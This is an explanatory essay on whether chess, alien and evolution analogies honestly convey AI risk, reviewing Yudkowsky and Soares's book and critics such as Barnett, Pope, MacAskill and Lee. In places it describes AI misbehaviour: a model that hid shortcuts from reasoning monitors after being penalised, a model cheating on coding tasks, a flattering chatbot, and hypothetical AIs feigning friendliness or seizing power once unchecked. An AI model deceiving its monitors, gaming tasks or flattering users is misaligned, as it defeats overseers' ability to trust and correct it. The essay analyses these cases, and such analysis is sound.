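# Are chess-engine, alien and evolution analogies honest ways to explain AI risk to the public?

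## Why does MIRI explain AI risk through analogies, and what would make one honest?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, and Nate Soares is its president. For about two decades it worked mainly on the technical side of misalignment, which occurs when an AI pursues something other than what its makers wanted. Since 2023 it has put public communication and policy first. Stewart (2024) wrote in MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* that it made this change because its staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

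In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". They mean the title literally. In a passage that MIRI (2025) reprinted in its year-end fundraising appeal, they write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so they explain much of the danger through comparisons, most often with chess engines, aliens and human evolution. They use chess engines, programs that beat every human player, to argue that a person can be sure of losing to a stronger mind without knowing which moves will do it. They use aliens to argue that a mind can be highly capable, and even pleasant to talk to, without wanting what humans want. They use human evolution to argue that a process can select hard for one thing and still produce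 minds that want something else.

Most chapters of the book open with a parable, a short invented story that resembles the situation the chapter discusses. One of the book's three parts is a single long story about a fictional AI that escapes its makers' control and wipes out humanity. Readers don't always separate such stories from the argument they introduce. MIRI (2025) shared praise on Bluesky from a reader who found the parables "very well told" and took them as an argument that nobody can easily predict where evolution will lead. A parable can explain what unpredictability means but can't be evidence for it, because the author decides how the story ends.

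### What MIRI planned to tell the public

MIRI set out its communications strategy in May 2024 in a post by Gretta Duleba, then its communications manager. It aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. The main audience was policymakers and their staff. Duleba thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they really grasped that misaligned AI would kill everyone, including their own children. She also wanted to reach the advisers policymakers listen to, especially those with a background in national security, and the general public, whose opinions matter to elected officials. Most of the material for these groups would be introductory. She wanted to keep talking to technical experts too, partly because she thought only they could hold MIRI to a high standard.

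Duleba rejected advice to be more diplomatic, writing, "We are simply telling the truth as we know it." She wrote that other organisations already offered a watered-down version, that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message would move anyone to measures this drastic. She wanted to hire writers who "know how to restrict themselves to valid arguments", but found few. She also planned a short, powerful book and a detailed online reference for the nuance the book would have to leave out. That reference became the online supplement of questions, answers and longer discussions that Yudkowsky and Soares publish on the book's website.

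Duleba's post suggests a reason for MIRI's use of analogies, though it doesn't mention them and MIRI's later accounts of its plans don't explain them. MIRI was not building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because it thought the abilities it feared most could not really be shown in a demo until it was too late. People tend to use comparisons when they can't demonstrate something and their audience can't follow the technical case.

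In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe described the writers' many false starts in trying to be both approachable and precisely honest. The staff also disagreed about their audience. Senior people knew the many ways clever insiders misread MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, and each group doubted that the other's approach would work. The team began testing messages in 2024, but at the end of 2025 MIRI still wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments were working, so its choice of comparisons for the book was probably based more on judgement than on data.

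MIRI does not appear to have replaced its 2024 strategy, but for 2026 it expected to produce less new material and to help other people use its existing library to raise the alarm with their own audiences. In 2026 it also started a news channel, AI StopWatch, and offered 1,000 free electronic copies of the book. In 2024 Duleba had pictured a newcomer who hears about MIRI on a talk show or on social media, gets interested, and looks up its website or a book. But when a video-maker repeats a comparison, their audience does not get the supplement, and most of them will never look for it.

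### Yudkowsky's warnings of 2008

Long before the book, Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts against reasoning by analogy. One of them, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), criticized the AI designer who expects a neural network to become intelligent because it is massively parallel, "just like the human brain". Yudkowsky pointed out that a computer chip adds numbers because its maker understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus. It would add just as well if no abacus had ever existed. He told readers to ask how a thing works inside rather than what it resembles. He closed by warning that surface resemblance fails most reliably when the reasoner has even a slight motive for choosing one comparison over another.

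Yudkowsky's *Failure By Analogy* (2008) tests arguments from analogy by how shocked you could justifiably be if the conclusion turned out to be false. You could be very shocked if Mercury turned up in the orbit of Mars, after centuries of observation and a theory confirmed to many decimal places, but not if house prices fell after twenty years of rising. Yudkowsky accepts some analogies. Someone who has crossed a river on a fallen log can reasonably try another log, and a mathematician can take a hint from an analogy because a proof comes afterwards. But analogies become less reliable as the things compared become more complex and less alike, and as the reasoner understands them less. Any comparison between superintelligence and something familiar has all three problems.

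The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* lays out the standard form of the inference he was attacking: S is similar to T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q, so T also has Q, or something like it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid used this form to argue that other planets may have inhabitants, since like Earth they orbit the sun and spin on an axis, and several have moons. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion, which would make Reid's argument weak but not worthless. The argument gives no reason to think that Earth has life because it spins and has a moon.

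The economist Robin Hanson answered Yudkowsky at the time in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), objecting that no feature is "deep" or "surface" in itself. If a hammer has the same colour and texture as a mask, that is irrelevant to how hard the hammer is to carry around, but it is the main thing to know if you want to hang it on a wall. This seems right, and it improves on Yudkowsky's rule by replacing a vague demand for depth with a question a speaker can answer: which feature matters for this particular conclusion?

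Yudkowsky's leading example also looks weaker now. He wrote that building a neural network and expecting it to think made no more sense than building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping for it to walk. Neural networks now underlie all the leading AI systems. His logical point still holds, because resembling a brain never guaranteed that a network would think. But a bad argument for a conclusion is not evidence against it, and this is as true of the book's comparisons as of the ones he attacked.

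Whether Yudkowsky is breaking his own rule depends on how he uses the comparison. An illustration explains an idea, and the evidence for the idea comes separately. An argument by analogy offers the comparison itself as a reason to believe that what is true of one thing is true of another. His 2008 posts are full of voodoo dolls and alchemists, all of them illustrations. He also supplied a good way to tell the two apart when he wrote that the Wright brothers could have explained lift to someone who had never seen a bird. If the case for AI danger is still convincing without any mention of chess, aliens or evolution, the comparison was an illustration; otherwise, it was the argument.

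### Barnett's charge and the replies

Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, argued in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024) that people rarely use analogies only to illustrate. He collected ten analogies from well-known figures, including Soares's use of evolution and Yudkowsky's comparison of a chatbot's personality to a character and the AI to the unseen actress playing it. Barnett wrote that audiences take such comparisons for arguments and that speakers often intend them that way. Whatever the speaker intends, he argued, the analogies usually leave audiences with a detailed but false picture of how future AI will behave.

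He distinguished three uses of an analogy: explaining a new concept, giving someone a mental picture, and serving as one example in a class of similar cases used to estimate how often something happens. He thought the first two may be good teaching but are generally bad as arguments. The third can be an argument, though a weak one until the speaker has searched for all the relevant cases, not just those that suit the conclusion.

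Barnett's best example came from a podcast in which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young but may still tear your face off as an adult, however well you raised it. Barnett asked why she chose a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. He had no complaint if Cotra only wanted to show that misalignment is possible. But if she wanted to show that it is plausible, he saw no reason to prefer the chimpanzee, except that it is frightening.

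As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, "plausible" can mean that an idea deserves a serious look or that it has a certain degree of probability. It is clearer to separate a possibility claim, that something can happen, from a likelihood claim, that it probably will. A single real case of the right kind can establish a possibility claim. A likelihood claim needs much more, either a fair sample of cases or an account of the mechanism that makes the outcome probable. The chimpanzee example shows that good treatment does not always produce a safe adult, but it does not show how often the same will be true of AI. The book's title, however, makes a likelihood claim of the strongest sort.

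One of several replies in the comments on Barnett's post was that most people are not abstract thinkers and need something concrete, so people worried about AI would lose the debate if they gave up analogies and their opponents kept them. This is a fair defence of using analogies to illustrate a claim, but not of using them as evidence for it, because an audience's need for an analogy does not make the analogy accurate. Neither side had data on what listeners take away from these analogies.

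The commenter who made this case for concreteness also proposed pairing each analogy with a plausible alternative and explaining why AI is closer to the first, or where it lies between the two. This works rather well with Barnett's two animals. A retriever is gentle largely because breeders chose gentle ancestors for many generations, while a chimpanzee in a family home has had only a kind upbringing. Comparing them raises the question of whether training an AI is more like breeding an animal or bringing one up, which a writer who uses only one of the animals answers without stating.

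The most fundamental reply is that nobody can forecast AI that does not yet exist without comparing it to something. Barnett had described a future in which people shape AIs to fill human roles and AIs become part of society, and he called it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Critics answered that this too is a comparison, between future systems and present ones, and that it may mislead because it feels natural. They have a point, but an extrapolation can be checked against each new AI system, while new AI systems don't make a comparison with chimpanzees any more or less informative. The reply does show that Barnett's preferred remedy, replacing analogies with detailed arguments, can't eliminate comparison altogether.

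Others thought he was objecting to the wrong thing. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and no one objects that the two differ in other ways. On this view, a comparison should always be judged by whether the speaker is using it to make a specific point or only to set a mood. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*, a 2023 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, is more sceptical of metaphors but reaches nearly the same conclusion. Its author distrusts any article of the form "AI is like X", especially one for the general public, and would accept at most "this aspect of AI is like X". He adds that people tend to over-interpret metaphors even when those who coined them know their limits.

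### A four-part test

These arguments lead to a test for whether an analogy is honest. None of the people quoted above proposed it in this form, but each part addresses a complaint that at least one of them made.

1. **The speaker names the shared feature that carries the conclusion.** "AI is like an alien" does not do this. "AI, like an alien, would have a mind that human evolution did not shape" does, and a listener can then ask whether that feature leads to danger.
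2. **The speaker states relevant differences where the audience will meet them.** A relevant difference is one that weakens the conclusion drawn, so most differences don't count. A caveat in the online supplement serves the people who read the supplement. It does nothing for someone who heard the comparison in a short clip.
3. **The speaker claims no more than the shared feature supports.** Most often this means not sliding from a possibility claim to a likelihood claim. A speaker with thirty seconds and no room for caveats can still pass by drawing a smaller conclusion.
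4. **The speaker does not pick a comparison for its emotional effect over equally apt ones.** In Yudkowsky's *Failure By Affective Analogy* (2008) he called analogies that work through good or bad feelings the most dangerous kind, with "Neural networks are decentralized, just like democracies" among his examples. A frightening comparison is acceptable if it really is the closest one.

The test applies to a particular use of an analogy, so the same comparison can pass in a chapter and fail in an interview. It doesn't assess the speaker's sincerity. Duleba's promise to tell the truth as MIRI knows it is a promise of sincerity, and Yudkowsky and Soares give every sign of believing what they write. But a sincere speaker can still fail the second part, without lying, by forgetting that the audience has never heard the standard objections. The test doesn't measure the effect on listeners either.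 Someone can pass all four parts and still leave half the audience picturing a film monster, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

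## Does human evolution show that AI training will go wrong?

The book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", opens with two aliens watching apes on the savannah and trying to predict how the apes will develop. Yudkowsky and Soares use the scene to begin comparing human evolution with AI training.

Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, meaning success in passing on one's genes, directly and through relatives. It gave humans desires that usually led to fitness in the conditions their ancestors lived in, such as a taste for sweet food, which is rich in energy, and a desire for sex. It did not give them a desire for genetic fitness itself, a concept nobody had until the twentieth century. Modern humans can satisfy their desires for sweetness and sex without the usual benefit to fitness. Sucralose is sweet but has almost no calories, and birth control allows sex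 without children. Someone who knew only what selection favoured would have struggled to predict either invention.

Developers train AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter of a neural network to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI will likewise come to want things that happened to accompany a good score during training, and that once it is powerful it will pursue them in ways its makers never intended. In their book, they conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*).

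Human evolution really happened, so unlike a parable it can show that something is possible. But "vanishingly unlikely" is a claim about likelihood, which one case can't support. Not knowing what an AI will want is also different from knowing that it will want something fatal. Robin Hanson's paraphrase of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), is mostly that training tells you little about what a mind will want long afterwards. To conclude that humans would go extinct, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to claim that most goals would leave no room for humans if a superintelligence pursued them hard, and evolution has little to do with that claim.

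The examples also have problems. In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, the reviewer objects that the craving for sugar now makes people obese and less fertile, so sucralose moves them closer to what selection favours, and nobody starves from eating sweetener instead of food. The reviewer finds the basic logic sensible but complains that "the trouble with analogies is that they don't tell me where to stop".

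Birth control is a better example, though critics dispute that too. They point out that people limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide or neglect, and that foragers had smaller families than farmers, for whom children were useful workers. They also point out that selection gave humans separate desires for sex, for children and for looking after them, and that most people still act on all three. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim that acting on these desires no longer maximizes people's fitness, not that people would abandon them. A rich couple who choose to have only one child are an example.

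### The sharp left turn

Soares has also used evolution for a different purpose. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which AI systems start to work very well in areas far beyond their training, including areas that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He expected their good behaviour not to carry over. He summarised this view there without arguing for it.

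Human history seems to fit both the sucralose argument, which is about what a trained mind wants, and the sharp left turn, which is about how abruptly its abilities outgrow its training. Human brains changed little over the last fifty thousand years, while people went from stone tools to nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky has pointed out that humans broke with genetic fitness long after they took up farming, in a burst of new technology. An observer checking at any earlier time would have found little wrong.

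Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the human leap came from a mechanism that AI development lacks. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it dies with them, and only small genetic changes reach the next generation. Humans got round this by teaching their children. In Pope's rough calculation, a brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, the time evolution takes to make one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

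In Pope's account, humans advanced quickly because their ancestors had been losing almost everything they learned. AI developers have no similar waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. Pope's figures are guesses, and a brain update may be worth more or less than a step of evolution, but his argument would still hold if he were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

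He did not rule out very fast progress. In 2023, he wrote that AIs might speed up AI research or seek out their own training data. He expected these to cause smaller jumps than culture did for humans, and thought that existing safety techniques would mostly keep working, as they had through earlier improvements in AI.

One reader replied that Pope had refuted a different sharp left turn from the one Soares described. On this reading, Soares is describing what happens once an AI reaches roughly human level and can reflect on itself, deceive people and have ideas no human has had, regardless of how it got there or how much computing power went into each stage. This seems a fair reading of Soares, but it defends his hypothesis by giving up the analogy with evolution. If the danger comes from reflection and deception, the case for it has to come from studying those abilities, and the speed of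 human cultural progress is irrelevant.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* is a later review of the debate. Its author thinks an improved version of the analogy gives reasons for both reassurance and concern, but ends up mostly pessimistic. The author also thinks part of the disagreement is about how much AIs will act on their own and how much people will supervise them.

### Which part of human history resembles training?

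Pope also rejected the sucralose argument. Each modern human is born with a new brain that learns in modern surroundings from the start. In Pope's terms, ancestral and modern humans are therefore separate training runs, and the difference between them does not help predict how a single trained system will behave when its surroundings change. An ancestral human who moved to a modern city and took up sucralose would resemble a trained AI at work in a new setting.

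Whether Pope is right depends on what one thinks selection was training. If it was the genome, then much the same genome did go from the savannah to the modern world, where the desires it builds stopped serving their old purpose. But AI developers train the network that does the thinking, not anything much like a genome, so Pope's version looks closer to what they do.

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay about artificial general intelligence, sets out a full alternative. Evolution corresponds to the engineers, the genome to the code they write, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and the adult to the trained AI. The essay's author still expected very difficult problems with the AI's motives under either comparison.

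Barnett and colleagues, who work at the AI company Mechanize, are more optimistic. They argue that gradient descent is more like human learning than like evolution, because gradient descent and human learning both directly change the connections that produce behaviour. They write that if you raise someone in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, you can predict quite reliably that they will think so too. On this view, you do get what you train for. The example is odd, because medieval Europe condemned usury and its bankers became very good at charging interest under other names. People reliably absorbed the opinion but acted on it less reliably.

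Yudkowsky and Soares give a different answer in the online supplement's *Human Values Are Contingent*. They argue that upbringing works on people because of the particular brains people have. For example, you wince when you see someone drop a rock on their toe. They guess that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a template, and that imagining someone's pain makes us feel some of it. An AI doesn't begin with a humanlike brain to use as a template, so it has to learn about humans from the outside. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't expect that raising an AI like a child would make it a good citizen. They admit that their account of empathy is oversimplified, but the objection depends only on the general point that the same lessons can affect different learners differently.

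### The genome in numbers

The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four kinds, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome takes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about 1,080 times as much as the genome.

This ratio is crude, because much of the genome is repetitive and a parameter is not a unit of knowledge. But both sides accept that the difference is large and that it matters. Selection can change a brain only through the genome, which is much too small to specify each of the brain's connections, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly.

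Barnett and colleagues infer that AI training gives much finer control than evolution, and so ties behaviour more closely and predictably to the training data. On another page of the supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same difference and conclude that an AI is less likely than a human to become a real friend. They argue that ancestral humans did better if others took them for good friends. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to lying, so genes that made people genuine friends were a simple way to make them seem like friends. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so it can produce an AI that sounds friendly throughout its training without being friendly. They compare this to predicting what drunk people will say without getting drunk yourself.

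Both inferences could be right. Finer control fits an AI more closely to what training measures, which is what the AI does and writes. Developers can therefore expect to get the behaviour they reward more reliably than evolution would, but to learn less from it about the AI's motive. That motive depends partly on how strongly gradient descent favours simple solutions. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it favours them to some extent, but think natural selection favours them much more strongly. We can't tell from the number of bytes whether real friendliness is simple enough for gradient descent to favour it.

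The supplement's argument also uses evolution as a contrast to AI training. In the sucralose example, AI training is worrying because it resembles evolution, while in the friendship example it is worrying because it differs. The two are consistent, since evolution could have missed its target and produced kindness through a shortcut that AI training lacks. But people who hear only about sucralose miss the difference, which is a large part of why Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to turn out worse than humans did.

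In a footnote to the same page, they "caution against generic biological analogies more broadly". Their example is the temptation in early 2023 to place chatbots at the level of an insect, a lizard or a small mammal, which they call a stretch at best because gradient descent is so different from natural selection. They recommend using only specific and narrow analogies, with care. (The main text compares the chatbots of 2024 to beavers and to people with amnesia.) They would presumably count the sucralose argument as specific and narrow. Its premise is specific and narrow, but its conclusion is very broad, since it is supposed to hold "no matter how it was trained".

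### Breeding dogs and hens

Other critics prefer to compare AI training with selective breeding. Nobody chose what natural selection would favour in humans, but dog breeders chose which animals would have puppies, and in what surroundings. Most dogs are now fairly safe around people, and the breeds that aren't were mostly bred for aggression.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist points to loyal dogs and meaty livestock as breeding successes. The pessimist answers with breeding experiments that went wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects evolved to eat larvae rather than to have fewer young. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got bullies that made their neighbours lay less. The optimist replies that such results surprise only a breeder who hasn't thought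 about what the selection rewards. The optimist adds that AI developers can supervise in far more detail than any breeder, because they can train on billions of examples of what they want, which leaves much less room for a strange solution.

None of these comparisons matches AI training on both of the points that critics care about.

| Process | What it changes | Who chooses what it favours |
|---|---|---|
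| Natural selection | The genome | Nobody |
| Selective breeding | The genome | The breeder |
| Human learning | Connections in the brain | Largely the genome, through built-in rewards |
| Gradient descent | Every parameter of the network | The developer |

Natural selection looks like the worst match in the table, but the table leaves out what happens after training. Defenders of the evolution analogy reply that breeding a dog never ends with the dog in charge. Human behavior diverged from reproductive fitness when technology gave people many new ways to get what they wanted, and an AI that went from helpful assistant to a position where it could seize power would similarly gain new options. Nobody can properly test in advance how it would use them. Giving a general of doubtful loyalty one battalion at a time wouldn't show what he would do with the whole army. You also couldn't learn how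 someone would rule the galaxy by telling them they are its emperor, because they wouldn't believe you.

How much this gap in the breeding comparison matters depends on whether AIs gain power suddenly. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs are like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. They think developers will notice and correct problems during that period. This works for problems that appear then, but not for an AI that behaves well until it no longer needs to. The comparisons with dogs and Microsoft don't show how likely such an AI is.

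### What the analogy has to prove

The philosopher Will MacAskill accepts the evolution analogy as a way to give laypeople the gist of AI training and to show that you don't automatically get what you trained for once conditions change. He rejects it as a measure of how hard that problem is. No one was steering evolution towards creatures that would pursue genetic fitness in new environments, but developers are trying to make AIs that behave well in new environments. They can test an AI in a huge range of situations, including ones designed to bring out bad behaviour. They can also shape a single mind throughout its training, look inside it to a limited extent, and train against a desire for power, which evolution often favoured.

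Jeremy Gillen, who defends the book's argument, replied that MacAskill had left out most of it. In Gillen's reconstruction, evolution and some examples from AI support only the premise that training shapes preferences in complicated ways that nobody understands well. That premise alone implies only that the task isn't trivial. The book adds that some of the complications are hard to spot and hard to fix, and that some will appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, corrected itself or built other AIs. The conclusion that nobody should try with anything like current knowledge depends on all of these premises. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would be saying only that "if any fool builds it, everyone dies" if the complications were all visible early and easy to solve.

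A critic replied that very few readers would take the chapter this way, and that a popular book can't claim such precision after the fact. The critic also said that the book never carefully discusses what happens when developers examine an AI partway through training and adjust it. Gillen couldn't remember such a discussion either, but thought a general audience didn't need one. He had also noted that the chapter doesn't support the premise that complications are hard to fix.

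Gillen's version is the better argument, and the analogy can support the modest point it is used to make there. But the argument then depends on its premises about spotting and fixing problems, which MacAskill thinks developers can do better than evolution could. A speaker who goes straight from the sucralose story to extinction skips these premises, which are what people disagree about.

### Evidence from AI training

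Evolution can't settle whether developers will spot and fix what goes wrong, because nobody was checking its results, but evidence from AI training can. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google. The company penalised a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

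Google wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the penalty made it discuss them less instead, so anyone who monitored the model only by reading its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. This case illustrates the same narrow point as sucralose, but does so better because it involves gradient descent, a developer with a clear intention and a measured result. Google also caught the problem, which supports MacAskill, and gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But the training had damaged one of the main tools for catching such problems, which supports the premise that some of them are hard to spot.

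Barnett and colleagues complain that the book's chapter on this subject cites almost no research on real AI systems. The supplement does list several cases, including a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot extremely flattering. A speaker can use cases like these, instead of evolution, to explain that training can produce something other than what the trainers wanted. A chatbot that learned to flatter people is as easy to understand as a story about sweetener, and listeners don't have to wonder whether genes are like parameters.

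The best remaining reason to bring up evolution is that humans gained the power to remake the world, which no AI in cases like these has done. Human evolution is still only one case, and humans went on loving their children after they gained that power.

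## Do the chess-engine and alien comparisons fit advanced AI?

In the online supplement's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to answer the common objection that nobody can know what a mind far smarter than any human would do. Stockfish 17, one of the strongest chess engines, plays much better than they do, so they could easily predict that it would win. They couldn't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play at least as well as Stockfish. They think that as AIs acting in the real world get smarter, it likewise becomes easier to predict that they will get what they are after, even though their actions become harder to predict.

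The chess comparison is right that you can expect to lose without being able to predict the moves. A speaker who can't answer "but how exactly would it beat us?" may therefore still be right about the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that the rules of chess fix the result of every possible line of play, but no player can see all the lines. A stronger player sees more of them, so if Stockfish makes a move that surprises you, you have reason to lower your estimate of your chances, even if you can't see why.

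You need two premises to predict that Stockfish will win: it is better at the game the two sides actually play, and the starting position does not favour its opponent too heavily. Yudkowsky and Soares state the first premise but not the second, which holds in chess because both sides start with the same pieces. The rules of chess also put the players in conflict, since one can win only if the other loses. The comparison therefore gives no reason to expect that an AI will want something people would have to resist.

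### How much is a rook worth?

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 700-point rating lead gives an expected score of about 0.98. If the stronger player starts without some of their pieces, and this handicap is worth 600 points, the lead shrinks to 100 points and the expected score to about 0.64. The player is as skilful as before but now has only a moderate advantage instead of a near-certain win.

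*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts Stockfish's rating at about 3700 and the human record at 2882, which gives Stockfish an expected score of about 0.99 against a human at that level. The comparison is rough because engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines. One rule of thumb values a pawn at about 200 rating points. Players usually count a queen as nine pawns, so playing without a queen should lower Stockfish's rating to about 1900, the level of a decent club player. One sceptic used a similar calculation to argue that no amount of intelligence would make up for a missing queen.

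Recent matches suggest otherwise, at least in fast games. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, have trained special versions to play with a piece missing. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the results of three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world. Applying the formula in reverse to these results shows how much of its lead Leela kept under each handicap.

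| Leela's missing piece | Type of game | Result for Leela | Lead implied by the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Bullet (a minute or two each) | Drawn match | 0 points |
| Rook | Blitz (a few minutes each) | Won 9.5–4.5 | About 130 points |
| Knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 | About 340 points |

If Leela is normally about 800 points ahead of a top human, playing without the rook lowered its strength by about 670 points, close to the 600 in the example. The matches were short, and Leela's hardware improved before the one at rook odds, but the results fit the wider record. By December 2025 the special versions had played over a million games, and according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a human needed nearly the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz against an engine without its queen. Leela Chess Zero (2026)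 then tried a version that started without its queen against opponents missing one knight. It scored over 86% in its first 300 blitz games against strong players, mostly international masters, so the organiser allowed longer games.

Longer games help the human. The *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, an earlier announcement, predicted that the version without a rook would play at about 2300 to 2500 in rapid games, which last longer than blitz. Giving up a rook would therefore lower its rating by well over 1,000 points. Leela has since beaten grandmasters at rook odds in rapid too. In classical chess, where games can last hours, people long assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any engine, but the Leela Chess Zero project now says even that is no longer guaranteed.

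An engine's strength also depends on whether it was trained for the particular game. Nobody had optimised ordinary Stockfish for playing a rook down, and one amateur reported beating it with that advantage on the first try.

So skill can overcome a bigger material deficit than the old rule of thumb implied, but how much bigger depends on the speed of the game and on practice at that kind of game. Nobody knows how much more skill an AI would need to overcome humans' control of all the armies and power stations. A superintelligence would also not have practised taking over the world a million times, though it might make up for some of that by thinking.

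An advanced AI could be very dangerous without being better than humans at everything, even if it had some foolish blind spots. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* shows a blocked position that a beginner can see is a draw, because White's extra pieces can't get through. Stockfish scores the position as winning for White until its search gets near the point where the rules declare a draw, yet it still beats every human.

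### Where the world differs from a chessboard

The journalist Timothy Lee accepts that AI may surpass humans and that developers can't reliably give it the goals they intend. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he doubts that it would become powerful enough to kill everyone. He calls chess a poor model for the real world because both players can see the whole board and the rules are simple enough for an engine to look many moves ahead. A general, by contrast, doesn't know where all the enemy's troops are. Experiments regularly surprise even the cleverest scientists, so progress often depends on running experiments, which takes time and equipment.

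Lee also finds a tension in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if evolution ran again, it would produce something very different from the peacock's tail, and that "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". But their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to figure out how DNA works, and could then design new forms of life. Lee suspects that living things and large societies are too complex for anyone to master by thought alone.

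A reader of Understanding AI replied with a passage in which the writer Gwern argues that fast control can make up for poor prediction. The plasma in a fusion reactor is chaotic and would escape in milliseconds if left alone, but fairly simple control systems hold it in place by reacting quickly. In the same way, an AI might steer an election or a war without being able to forecast it.

This partly resolves the tension, because predicting what evolution will do on its own is a different task from making an organism do what you want. But fast control requires fast feedback, which a reactor's control system gets almost immediately, while someone designing an organism has to wait for it to grow. Another reader pointed out that very small-scale experiments can be quick and that an AI could run many at once. That would help, but it doesn't justify expecting results within a week.

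Lee's objection about resources is stronger. A rogue AI would start far behind governments and large companies, which would not want to give up their power. He notes that the physicists of the Manhattan Project and the codebreakers of Bletchley Park helped win the Second World War, but Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge, because the scientists' ideas were useless without the state's resources. These examples are a weak test, since Fermi and Turing weren't trying to overthrow anyone. The odds games also show that a large enough advantage in skill can beat an opponent who starts with more pieces, though only for handicaps that somebody has measured.

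Lee's last objection is that a human can easily avoid being humiliated by a chess engine by running another copy of it and playing the moves it recommends, which would win about half the time. He expects that rival companies will have AIs nearly as good as the best one, and that people will be able to give copies of an AI different goals. He therefore thinks humanity would have expert help against any AI that went rogue.

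Readers answered that a second-best superintelligence able to hold off the best one could also destroy us, and wouldn't care more about us because we had asked for its help. The chess version works because your copy of Stockfish has no plans of its own, and only if you play every move it suggests. A government that followed an AI's advice that closely in a war would have handed control of the war to the AI. So Lee's remedy depends on having at least one powerful AI that people can trust, and he has already agreed that nobody knows how to make one reliably. He could still be right that AIs with different goals would get in each other's way.

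Defenders of the chess comparison also say that it understates the danger. Stockfish can only make legal chess moves, but an AI in the real world could look for actions that nobody had thought to forbid. This is a fair point, but people aren't confined by the rules of a game either. They can refuse to play or switch off the machine, and Stockfish has never had to beat an opponent who was free to do that.

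### What people mean by "alien"

A chess engine has one aim, which its makers chose, so speakers who want to discuss what an AI might want often compare it to an alien instead.

In his 2019 book "Human Compatible", the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell uses aliens to question why people are so calm about AI. He imagines a superior alien civilisation announcing that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years. The news would cause panic, but he likens humanity's response to the prospect of superhuman AI to an automatic out-of-office email. Russell also points out that people have some say over AI, which they would not have over aliens.

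Yudkowsky's comparison of an AI to an unseen actress playing a character is about motives. He and Soares express the same idea with masks in the supplement's *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, writing that what matters is the machinery that picks which mask to put forward, and what drives it. Elsewhere in the supplement, they note that a model playing a grizzled sea captain doesn't turn into one.

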